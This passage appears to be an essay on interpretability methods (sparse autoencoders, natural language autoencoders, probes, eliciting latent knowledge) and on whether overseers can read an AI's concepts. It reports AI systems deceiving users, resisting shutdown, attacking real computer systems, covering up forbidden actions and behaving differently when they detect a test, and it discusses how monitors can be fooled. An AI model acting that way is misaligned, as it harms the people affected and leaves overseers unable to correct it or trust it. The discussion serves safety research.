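Training an SAE on a network that has learned nothing shows how much of the SAE's readability comes from something other than what a network learns. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using both the trained models and versions with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 entries and had a language model write a short explanation of each. The same language model then used the explanation to judge whether a marked-up text highlighted the words that activated the entry.

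In many settings, the explanations for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. Scores fell to nearly chance in a control where the same word got a new random representation each time it appeared, so the test does not always produce high scores.

The readable labels probably came from the text. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and even a random network produces a recognisable activation each time it appears, so an SAE can learn an entry for it. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks usually responded to only one word or a few at every depth, while the deeper entries from trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The trained networks had therefore learned something that the explanation scores did not reflect.

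This is a serious problem for anyone looking for unfamiliar concepts. A random network has no learned concepts, yet its SAE features still received readable labels. A network full of non-human concepts would presumably yield readable labels too, because it would process the same words. The problem may be smaller with other data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts don't correspond to rare symbols in the input.

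### Dictionaries that fit without matching

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They stored 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. As in real text, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

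When every feature was equally common, one type of dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. Another explained about 67% of the variation but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. A dictionary can therefore fit well whether it is nearly perfect or almost entirely wrong.

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. In some, the dictionary's directions were fixed at random values; in others, the directions could move only a limited distance from a random start; and in others, the patterns that activated each entry were random. If the usual scores measured how well an SAE had found the model's features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher.

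| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these restricted dictionaries may still have learned a good deal. A direction that had to stay close to its random start could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to have an overlap of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. The results show that good scores can't establish that ordinary SAEs have found real features, though they may have.

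Even the ordinary SAEs in this comparison left 15% of the variation unexplained. Unfamiliar concepts could be in that remainder, or they could be mislabeled in the part the SAEs do explain.

SAEs trained on the same network can also learn different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which the results depended heavily on the training settings and the random starting weights. Two dictionaries with different entries may reconstruct the same activations about equally well, yet at most one of them can be the network's own list of features. A researcher who trained only one SAE would not see this disagreement. An entry that appears in every run is better evidence of a feature the network uses, although concepts that are frequent in the text would also tend to reappear.

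Labels can also fail on new examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied an SAE with a million entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with very readable labels, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

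Human judges compared texts that failed to activate a feature with the ones that normally activated it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. The SAE therefore responded differently to texts that the judges mostly could not tell apart.

Such a failure has at least two possible explanations. The SAE may have left a gap in the feature, for example because an entry for "algebra" took over some of the cases that belonged to "maths". Or the feature may track a narrower property that nobody has noticed, and the label may describe only what its best-known examples have in common. About 94% of the readable features responded to more than half of the new texts, so most labels passed this test. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that needed a long context, and some of these might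 well represent unfamiliar concepts. They also found that larger SAEs had less reliable features on average.

### Translating activations into English

Some newer tools replace the dictionary with sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a round trip from an activation to an English text and back. A copy of the language model, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and z is the text, training reduces the average of

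‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reconstructions for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variation. The tool also did better than SAEs in their audits. Without seeing the training data, auditors who had the tool found the model's hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. The descriptions sometimes referred directly to reward-model bias, though the invented study did not appear in the tool's training text.

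If a concept has no English word, the verbalizer could describe it in a phrase, as an English speaker might describe "gezelligheid". It could also name the nearest familiar concept, leave the concept out, or develop a private code with the reconstructor. The scoring rule alone doesn't favour English over a private code, because it rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation.

Some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. The garbled text may have been a compact code for ordinary content. But if any of it conveyed something that English expresses badly, this training would have suppressed it.

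The finished descriptions seem to contain little private code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found the same with a rewrite that kept the meaning. The descriptions therefore seem either to put an unfamiliar concept into existing words, which may be wrong, or to omit it. Omissions may account for some of the 20–40% of the variation that the reconstructions missed.

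Wrong descriptions are common and often close to the truth. Given a text about Korean royal records, the verbalizer named a specific historical source that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and they advise reading them for themes. This is sensible for familiar material but would be risky with an unfamiliar concept, because the nearest familiar theme may be what misleads the reader.

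The reconstructor is a weak check on such errors. Denamganaï tested one publicly released tool with pairs of descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the true description above one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival differed from the true description by only one false claim, it ranked the true one higher just 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given a standard error of about 7 points. The false claims were all about the conversation, where anyone could check them, so the test doesn't directly measure how well the reconstructor detects false claims that can't be checked that way.

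Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation. Someone could find a house from the description "the house opposite the bakery" without learning who lives there. Similarly, "a text about warm or mixing gases" might let the reconstructor rebuild the activation for entropy quite well without explaining what entropy is.

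The describing model can also add its own concepts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods that read activations, using questions such as which currency a country uses. A model that received only the original text did at least as well as both methods. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 64% and 38% for the two methods. When the describing model contained information that the other model lacked, its answers tended to reflect that information. A confident description of an unfamiliar concept might therefore come from the describing model's vocabulary rather than from the activation.

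Descriptions of a model's activations can still reveal more than its direct answers do. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, to judge when a book was written, an essay writer's native language and a blogger's age. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

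But longer training didn't always help. Scores for the period of a book and for the hidden steps in mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that later training replaced this information with details more useful for rebuilding the activation. An unfamiliar concept could disappear from the descriptions in the same way. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones throughout training, but the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they used this reward only briefly at the end.

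All of these tests have answers with English names, as does the test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). That paper applied the tool to the difference between the original model and models trained to hide a secret word, and recovered the word for most of them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a different method, which scores candidate phrases by how well they match an activation. Its answer is always an existing phrase, even if none fits well.

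The evidence therefore doesn't show what these tools would do with a concept that has no English word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a backdoor, a secret trigger planted in training that changes a model's behaviour. The model might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods could detect it. They say this hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. However, an audit that missed such information would not usually reveal the omission.

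### What SAEs can do without a complete account

The case for SAEs depends more on what happens when researchers change the features than on how the features are labelled. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment by Lindsey and others as their standard for a good test. Lindsey's team prompted Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model produced "Austin". When the team replaced this feature with one for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

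A wrong label would probably have failed this test. The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a layer's calculation instead of just rebuilding its activations. But the answer came from the original model, so an error in the imitation would tend to make the edit fail. The main drawback is that this kind of analysis takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt.

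Many uses also need only a few reliable features, rather than a full list of the model's concepts. Tian and colleagues list several, including steering a model's behaviour, tracing its circuits, exploring datasets and finding surprising information in activations. In one of the audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculating tool that the researchers had secretly rigged. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the difference. SAE features for "ends in 91" were active before the model used the tool, which helped to show that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that.

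This defence works for concepts that someone can already name. A search for concepts that people lack depends much more on completeness, because a few successful labels provide little information about the features that are unlabelled or mislabelled.

### Four tests, and what each can miss

Researchers can use four kinds of test to tell a familiar concept in an unfamiliar code from a concept that people don't have.

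| Test | Evidence for a familiar concept | Evidence for a non-human concept |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery by a decoder | A decoder for a known concept works on new inputs | Decoders for the known candidates work only in part |
| Prediction after teaching | People predict new cases from an existing label | Existing labels fail, but people improve after studying examples |
| Causal intervention | An edit has the effect that the label predicts | An edit has a consistent effect that no known label predicts |
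| Unexplained remainder | Known concepts account for nearly all of the behaviour | A large part remains, and it follows a pattern |

A fair test of whether a decoder can recover a concept would run the same decoder on an untrained network, as the Othello researchers did with their probes, and compare each description with close alternatives, as Denamganaï did. Even then, a decoder can recover a concept that the network doesn't use, such as "giraffe" in the drawing model. Failure isn't conclusive either, because the researchers may have tried the wrong labels, as the Othello researchers did when they looked for black and white discs.

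One way to test a description of a direction is to teach it to people and have them predict the direction's value in new cases. The most informative cases are those where rival descriptions disagree. If someone slowly compresses a gas in an insulated cylinder, the gas gets warmer but its entropy stays nearly the same. People taught the label "warm, or mixing" would expect the direction's value to rise, while people taught entropy would not. This test is stricter than asking whether a label fits the examples that inspired it.

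A good version of this test would include the kind of comparison group that the AlphaZero grandmasters lacked. Even then, people's failure to learn a concept would be only weak evidence that it is alien, and those who succeed may have learned a different rule that correlates with the concept in the examples they saw. Their success also would not show that the network uses the concept.

A causal intervention could test whether the direction tracks only entropy. A researcher could take a warm gas and a mixed gas with equal entropy and swap the direction's value between them. If the direction tracks only entropy, the swap should change nothing, and changing the value to match a different entropy should affect the model's predictions in the same way for both gases.

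But an edit can succeed even if the model doesn't represent the labelled concept as a single unit. Adding the "giraffe" direction to the drawing model would produce a giraffe because that direction sets all fifty variables at once. A more revealing test would be to change one variable to a value that no known animal has and see whether the drawing changes accordingly. The handicapped SAEs did as well as ordinary ones at changing single facts, which is another reason not to rely on a successful edit alone. Interventions also require a candidate direction, so they can't reveal a concept that nobody has found.

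**The unexplained remainder.** Researchers can measure how much of the variation in a model's activations the known features leave out, or how much worse the model performs when its activations are replaced with reconstructions built from those features. This is the only one of the four tests that doesn't start from a candidate concept. A large remainder doesn't prove that the model has non-human concepts, since it may consist of noise, rare familiar features or codes that aren't linear.

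A small remainder can also contain many missed features. In the artificial data with about 20 active features at a time, a feature that appears in one input out of 100,000 accounts for about one two-millionth of the variation, so an SAE could miss it entirely with no visible effect on its score. Some concepts would leave no remainder at all. The entries for "warm gas" and "mixing gases" can rebuild both activations exactly, even though neither entry stands for entropy.

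## Which kind of alienness threatens oversight

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's customer accounts and may share a customer's records only if the customer has consented. An overseer wants to use the agent's activations to check that it follows this rule, because its written explanations might be wrong. Nobody has run this experiment, but how probes work and how they have performed on other concepts suggest what would happen for each combination of encoding and concept.

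### One concept in four combinations

| How the agent represents consent | What a probe returns | Does it fail on new cases? | Would more effort repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concept, familiar encoding | A clear signal for consent | Rarely | There is little to repair |
| Human concept, unfamiliar encoding | A signal for consent mixed with other features | Yes, when unusual features appear together | Yes, with a better decoder and more varied examples |
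| Non-human concept, familiar encoding | A clear signal for something close to consent | Yes, wherever the two concepts differ | Only if people find the differences and learn the concept |
| Non-human concept, unfamiliar encoding | A noisy signal for something close to consent | Yes, for both reasons | Better decoding removes the noise but not the mismatch |

With an unfamiliar encoding, the main problem is interference. Suppose the direction for consent overlaps by 0.3 with the direction for "signed document" and by 0.3 with the direction for "polite thanks". A letter that thanks the agent and attaches a signed complaint produces a consent reading of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, although the customer hasn't consented to anything. If the overseer counts any reading above 0.5 as consent, the probe reports consent wrongly. Anyone who reads the letter can see that the customer didn't consent, so the overseer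 can label such mistakes correctly and add them to the training examples. The probe can then learn weights that cancel the overlaps.

A non-human concept is harder to notice. Hewitt and colleagues call a machine's version of sentiment "sentiment_M", and we can likewise call the agent's version of consent "consent_M". Suppose consent_M matches consent in 99% of ordinary conversations, but is also present in some where customers accepted terms they couldn't have understood. A probe for consent_M would agree with the human labels 99% of the time, and the overseer might blame the other 1% on noise or careless labelling. A more precise readout wouldn't help, because it would still measure consent_M rather than consent.

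The overseer would have to collect the disagreements and look for a pattern. If people learned to predict consent_M from examples, it would be a new concept, and the company could decide whether it was an acceptable substitute. If nobody could learn it, the overseer could still measure it and refuse to rely on it. Someone can also check consent outside the network by phoning the customer and asking.

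*Concept frustration* (2026) describes a possible warning sign. It starts with models built to base their predictions on a fixed list of human concepts. If the list leaves out information that matters for the task, this can make the listed concepts contradict one another. An overseer whose list contained "said yes", "read the terms" and "was free to refuse" might find that the agent relates these three in contradictory ways. This would show that the list was incomplete, but not what was missing.

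When the concept is non-human and the encoding is unfamiliar, better decoding can create false confidence. Removing the interference might raise a probe's accuracy from 90% to 99%. The problem would then seem solved, even though the remaining 1% error rate came from the wrong concept.

### Why encoding is the nearer danger

An overseer can miss a familiar concept, such as "deceiving the user", if it is rare, because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may have no entry for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, the dictionary covered at most about 3% of the model's concepts, or about 1% counting only the roughly 12 million entries that became active in the researchers' sample.

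The billion is only an estimate. The missing concepts are also probably rarer than the ones in the dictionary, so the dictionary would account for much more than 1% of what the model does on a typical input. But overseers often care about rare events. If a model deceived its user in one conversation out of a million, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a case, while a billion conversations would contain about a thousand cases.

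People already have a concept of deception, so they can write examples of it and train a probe on them without waiting for dictionary learning to find a matching feature. But the examples have to make the model deceive someone, because a probe trained on stories about con artists may only detect deception as a topic. Researchers would have to set up situations in which the model has a reason to deceive and they know the truth, which is difficult.

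AI laboratories have recently become less ambitious about reading whole models. In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI might arrive first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Google DeepMind's team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems directly.

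Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team could have good reasons for this change whether or not models contain alien concepts, so the change is weak evidence of whether they do. But it means that overseers shouldn't expect a complete inventory of a model's concepts soon.

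Overseers may also learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's reasoning stays in its activations, decoding them becomes more important, even if the model uses only human concepts.

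A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model believes it is in a simulation. Pierucci and colleagues describe an Anthropic investigation of security tests in 2026. The testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up let the models reach other organisations' real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making the evidence clearer didn't reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

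Anthropic's tools gave only weak evidence that some of the models' statements were more confident than their internal states or inconsistent with them. Pierucci and colleagues stress that the case is not evidence of a non-human concept. Anyone can understand the question "Is this system real?", but investigators struggled to find the model's answer.

### The diamond in the vault

Conceptual mismatch could be a deeper danger, because an overseer might decode a system completely and still not know how to find the answer to a human question in it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses what a camera has shown so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The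 AI then chooses actions whose predicted pictures people rate highly.

People will give a high rating to a picture of the diamond on its pedestal, even if the actions that lead to that picture would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the picture accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report such facts when the camera doesn't show them.

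The obvious approach is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the training answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened. But Christiano and colleagues point out that two different kinds of reporter would give the right answers in those cases: a "direct translator", which checks for the diamond in the predictor's model of the world, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

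The same problem could arise with the agent that manages customer accounts:

| What happened | Direct translator: did the customer consent? | Human simulator: did the customer consent? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer understood the request and agreed | Yes | Yes |
| The customer refused | No | No |
| The agent's wording misled the customer in a way that no reviewer would notice | No | Yes |

Training data with only the first two kinds of case can't distinguish the reporters. Adding cases of the third kind could make things worse, because reviewers would label them "yes" and training would then favour the human simulator.

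### Ontology identification

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a person's. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a simplified version of this problem, in which the AI and the person each reason with a network of connected variables and the task is to find which variables correspond.

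The mapping can be simple. A person's model might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. To translate, one searches the points for the diamond and reports which place it is in.

Translation would be harder if the predictor represented only atoms, since "diamond" would then be a pattern among many variables. It could also be hard if the predictor used broader concepts than people do. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to individuals' beliefs or preferences. Such an AI might predict exactly what a customer will say without a variable for whether the customer has consented. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches,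 in which the AI's variables are neither simply more detailed nor simply broader than ours.

One might try to favour the direct translator by penalising complicated reporters. Training would then minimise

errors on known answers + λ × complexity

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Neither reporter makes errors on the known answers, so the simpler one wins. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, but the size of that model doesn't depend on the AI. The direct translator can be simple if the predictor is small, but may need more and more rules as the predictor grows. Suppose the human simulator has a complexity of 100, and the direct translator has a complexity of 10 for a small predictor and 200 for a large one. Training would choose the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one, so a successful test on a small system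 could give false comfort.

Penalising slow reporters is more promising because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for each question. Christiano and colleagues think this may still fail if the human reasoning is easy to imitate, but they couldn't rule the approach out. They also suggest comparing answers across similar cases, since a reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it may be simulating a person.

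In these worst-case arguments, Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible system that would defeat it, even if such a system is unlikely. Their argument therefore shows that no known method is guaranteed to work, but not how often the methods would fail in practice. They were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

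The argument also doesn't depend on alien concepts in the narrow sense. It concerns plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and assumes that the AI understands them well enough to predict how people would answer. A translation exists, but people can't check it when they can't tell what happened.

### When no translation exists

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that an AI's concepts might not translate at all. He gave two reasons why nobody knew what GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was thinking. People couldn't read its matrices of numbers, a problem that a perfect decoder would solve. The contents behind them were also very likely alien, "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking", and would remain so even if decoded.

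Researchers have since found many familiar concepts in models larger than GPT-3, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. But Pierucci and colleagues warn that most methods find human concepts because they start with one and search for it. They compare this to Fermi's question about why we see no aliens in such a large universe. If we have mostly searched for familiar concepts, finding few unfamiliar ones is only weak evidence that few exist.

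John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, worked out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. The argument, which Wentworth calls oversimplified, goes roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals and are far more powerful than humans, so people will have almost no bargaining power unless the systems share human interests.
2. Human concepts have no faithful translation into the systems' own concepts, perhaps because any such translation would be too long to fit in the system.
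3. Nobody can then make a system care about human values or follow instructions as people mean them. A system that wanted to keep "humans" around would use its own version of the category, and might replace people with something cheaper that fitted it.
4. Once such a system changes the world on a large scale, the differences between its concepts and ours become fatal.

Interpretability wouldn't prevent this, because it would find only rough correlations that fail in new situations, much as a probe for consent_M would. The systems would also have a reason to hide their long-term aims, since they could work out that these would eventually conflict with ours.

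Wentworth says the second step really rests on the expectation that a faithful translation would be long, and that people would need great precision to build it into a system. Length would matter because each part adds a chance of error. If a translation has ten parts and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole translation is right 99% of the time. With 1,000 parts, the figure falls to 37%.

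Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that human concepts fail to translate, and he considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable if so. Multiplying the two gives about a 10–20% chance that translation fails and catastrophe follows. Even someone who expects most concepts to translate could therefore regard this as one of the largest risks.

### Natural abstractions

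Wentworth mostly expects the opposite because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which proposes that the structure of the world leads very different minds to many of the same concepts. For example, someone who wants to predict how a gas will affect a thermometer can ignore nearly all the details of its molecules and use its temperature. An AI that made such predictions efficiently would probably need something like temperature too. Wentworth argues that if the hypothesis is right, most human concepts could be translated faithfully and reasonably briefly into a powerful AI's concepts.

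In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky agreed with part of this, saying it wouldn't be surprising to find an AI with a distinct concept of electrons, because electrons belong to the natural world. Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern possible actions, and most when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective because how easy something is depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them.

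Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) heavily reflective. If he is right, the natural abstraction hypothesis could hold for physics but fail for the concepts that overseers most need.

Consent seems to be partly reflective. Any observer could record that a customer said yes, but whether the customer understood what they were agreeing to depends on what people find easy to understand, which is Yudkowsky's own example. An agent's concept of consent might therefore match ours when customers plainly accept or refuse, but not when they are confused or under pressure.

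The line between natural and reflective concepts is unclear. One commenter listed "marriage" as a concept that isn't reflective, but another objected that people who give different weight to law, religion and tradition disagree about whether a couple is married.

Another commenter argued that an AI would need to represent human values to predict human behaviour, because people act on what they value. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes, even if the students never reach that answer. Similarly, representing consent would help an AI predict customers' behaviour, because people who have been tricked behave differently once they find out. But the commenter saw little reason to expect the AI to adopt the values it represented.

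Yudkowsky suspected that the main disagreement was about whether current training methods can reliably aim an AI at anything its builders intend, even if the translation is short. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect them to either, and that his hopes mostly depend on other approaches. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, human concepts would be available inside an AI, but someone would still have to find them and make the AI act on them.

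### Overseers with AI assistants

An overseer who lacks a concept might learn it from an AI. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could teach the concept in conversation, and that researchers could then test how well the person predicts the concept's value in new cases. An overseer could use this test to check whether people had learned consent_M, because running the machine gives the correct values.

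The vault's overseers need a translation in the other direction. They already know what it means for a diamond to be in a room, and want to use the machine's model of the world to find out whether it is there. In the hardest cases, they have no measured value to check the reporter's answer against. Teaching people the machine's concepts could still help if it let them identify which of the machine's variables represent the diamond.

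Christiano and colleagues consider one proposal in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then supplies the true answers. This would defeat a reporter that imitates a typical viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful viewer who checks for every trick a human could invent. The AI might later use a trick based on physics that no human understands.

Under a second proposal, AI assistants would explain new discoveries to people. Christiano and colleagues find a problem even if the assistants are honest, because training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one to explain it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which would predict a protein's shape, with a model that could explain why the protein folds that way. If explanation takes far more compute, assistants trained with about as much compute as the AI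 could leave people knowing less than the AI does.

A third proposal is to search directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the most predictive model might not contain a diamond. People who adopted it could predict every picture from the camera and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the right correspondence might "click into place" once people could examine such a model in detail, but they wanted a procedure people could follow and didn't have one.

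AI assistance is therefore most convincing for concepts whose values researchers can measure or whose consequences they can eventually observe. It protects less against a system that can permanently hide what happened.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that an AI might be safe even if nobody could translate its motives. The essay was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that superintelligent systems with such drives will take over the world.

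Carlsmith first questions how strange the drives will be. Language models learn from so much human writing that they acquire concepts such as honesty and harm early in training. By contrast, people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection couldn't shape them to pursue it directly. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but the concept is at least available to shape its motives.

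The influence of human writing could weaken if AI systems learned mainly from one another. Pierucci and colleagues review work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and then trained on a task that didn't reward them for using it. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary language. In other experiments, agents that developed their own codes also changed their internal representations to suit them. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that long joint training could produce shared concepts that people lack, but they don't report a case of this.

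Carlsmith accepts that motives may turn out to be strange anyway, but disputes that this leads to disaster. An AI that will decide the whole future may need values that are almost exactly right, but one that follows instructions mainly needs to refuse "rogue" actions, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. It can judge each action directly, for example by asking whether the action involves lying, without trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Its concept of lying wouldn't have to match ours exactly. Carlsmith points out that image classifiers can still be reliable enough for real use even though they are vulnerable to adversarial examples that wouldn't fool people.

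Whether a small mismatch is tolerable depends partly on how many actions the AI considers. Suppose consent_M wrongly approves 1% of the actions that customers haven't consented to. If the AI considers one such action, the chance of a wrong approval is 1%. If it considers 100, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 actions, it is over 99.99%. An AI that chooses the most profitable approved action might then often choose one that customers haven't consented to.

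Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that pursues a long-term goal may find a harmful route that its prohibitions don't cover. Carlsmith therefore wants to limit the AI's harmful options as well as shape its motives. He also argues that a slight wish for power wouldn't be enough to make an AI attempt a takeover if it disliked the necessary actions or feared failure. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI.

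These arguments are strongest for systems of moderate ability that have few dangerous options. Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations. He also says it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to refuse power if their drives are strange. He wants people to use earlier systems to find a better arrangement quickly.

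### Deception with human concepts

Even an AI whose concepts all matched ours could deceive people. To deceive a customer, an agent needs to represent what is true, what the customer believes and how to change that belief, and people have these concepts too. The agent could understand consent exactly as we do and still forge a customer's agreement because that was the fastest way to finish its task. Sharing our concepts would make the forgery easier for an overseer to recognise, but wouldn't stop the agent from committing it.

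Most of the misbehaviour that researchers have seen so far is of a familiar kind. Carlsmith notes that models have deceived people and resisted shutdown, but usually for reasons that people can understand, such as completing a task or being helpful. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case in which an AI went rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. Lindsey reports more recent incidents, also of familiar kinds, in which AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

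Human language doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. Pierucci and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had around 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, but the amount of material made it hard to reconstruct what had happened.

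A model can also use a familiar concept to undermine a test. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Schoen and others in which models took fewer covert actions when they recognised in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and more when the researchers removed that reasoning. Other experiments suggest that detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it and representing it in a way researchers can adjust are partly separate. The ordinary human term "evaluation awareness" may therefore cover several things inside a model, and a probe for one could miss the others.

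### Comparing the risks

For current systems, unfamiliar encoding and ordinary deception seem more urgent dangers than concepts people can't understand. Investigators already face plain-language questions that they can't answer from a model's activations, and AI systems have deceived people in documented incidents. Nobody has documented a comparable incident caused by a concept that people couldn't understand.

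Conceptual mismatch could become more dangerous as systems grow more capable. An overseer can often detect a badly decoded concept because the results are noisy, but a clean measurement of the wrong concept can pass every test that uses familiar cases. The concept doesn't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a small difference between consent and consent_M is enough if the system searches for actions that exploit it.

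The mismatch is also likely to matter most for concepts such as consent, harm and permission to shut a system down, because these depend on human minds and overseers need them in unusual situations. A system that classified consent differently from us could harm people without its monitor detecting a problem, whereas a different classification of electrons might only be puzzling.

The two dangers are connected, because overseers can't tell how many of a model's concepts are unfamiliar when they haven't decoded most of the model. Better decoding is therefore useful whichever danger is greater, as long as overseers don't treat an accurate readout as proof that they understand the concept.
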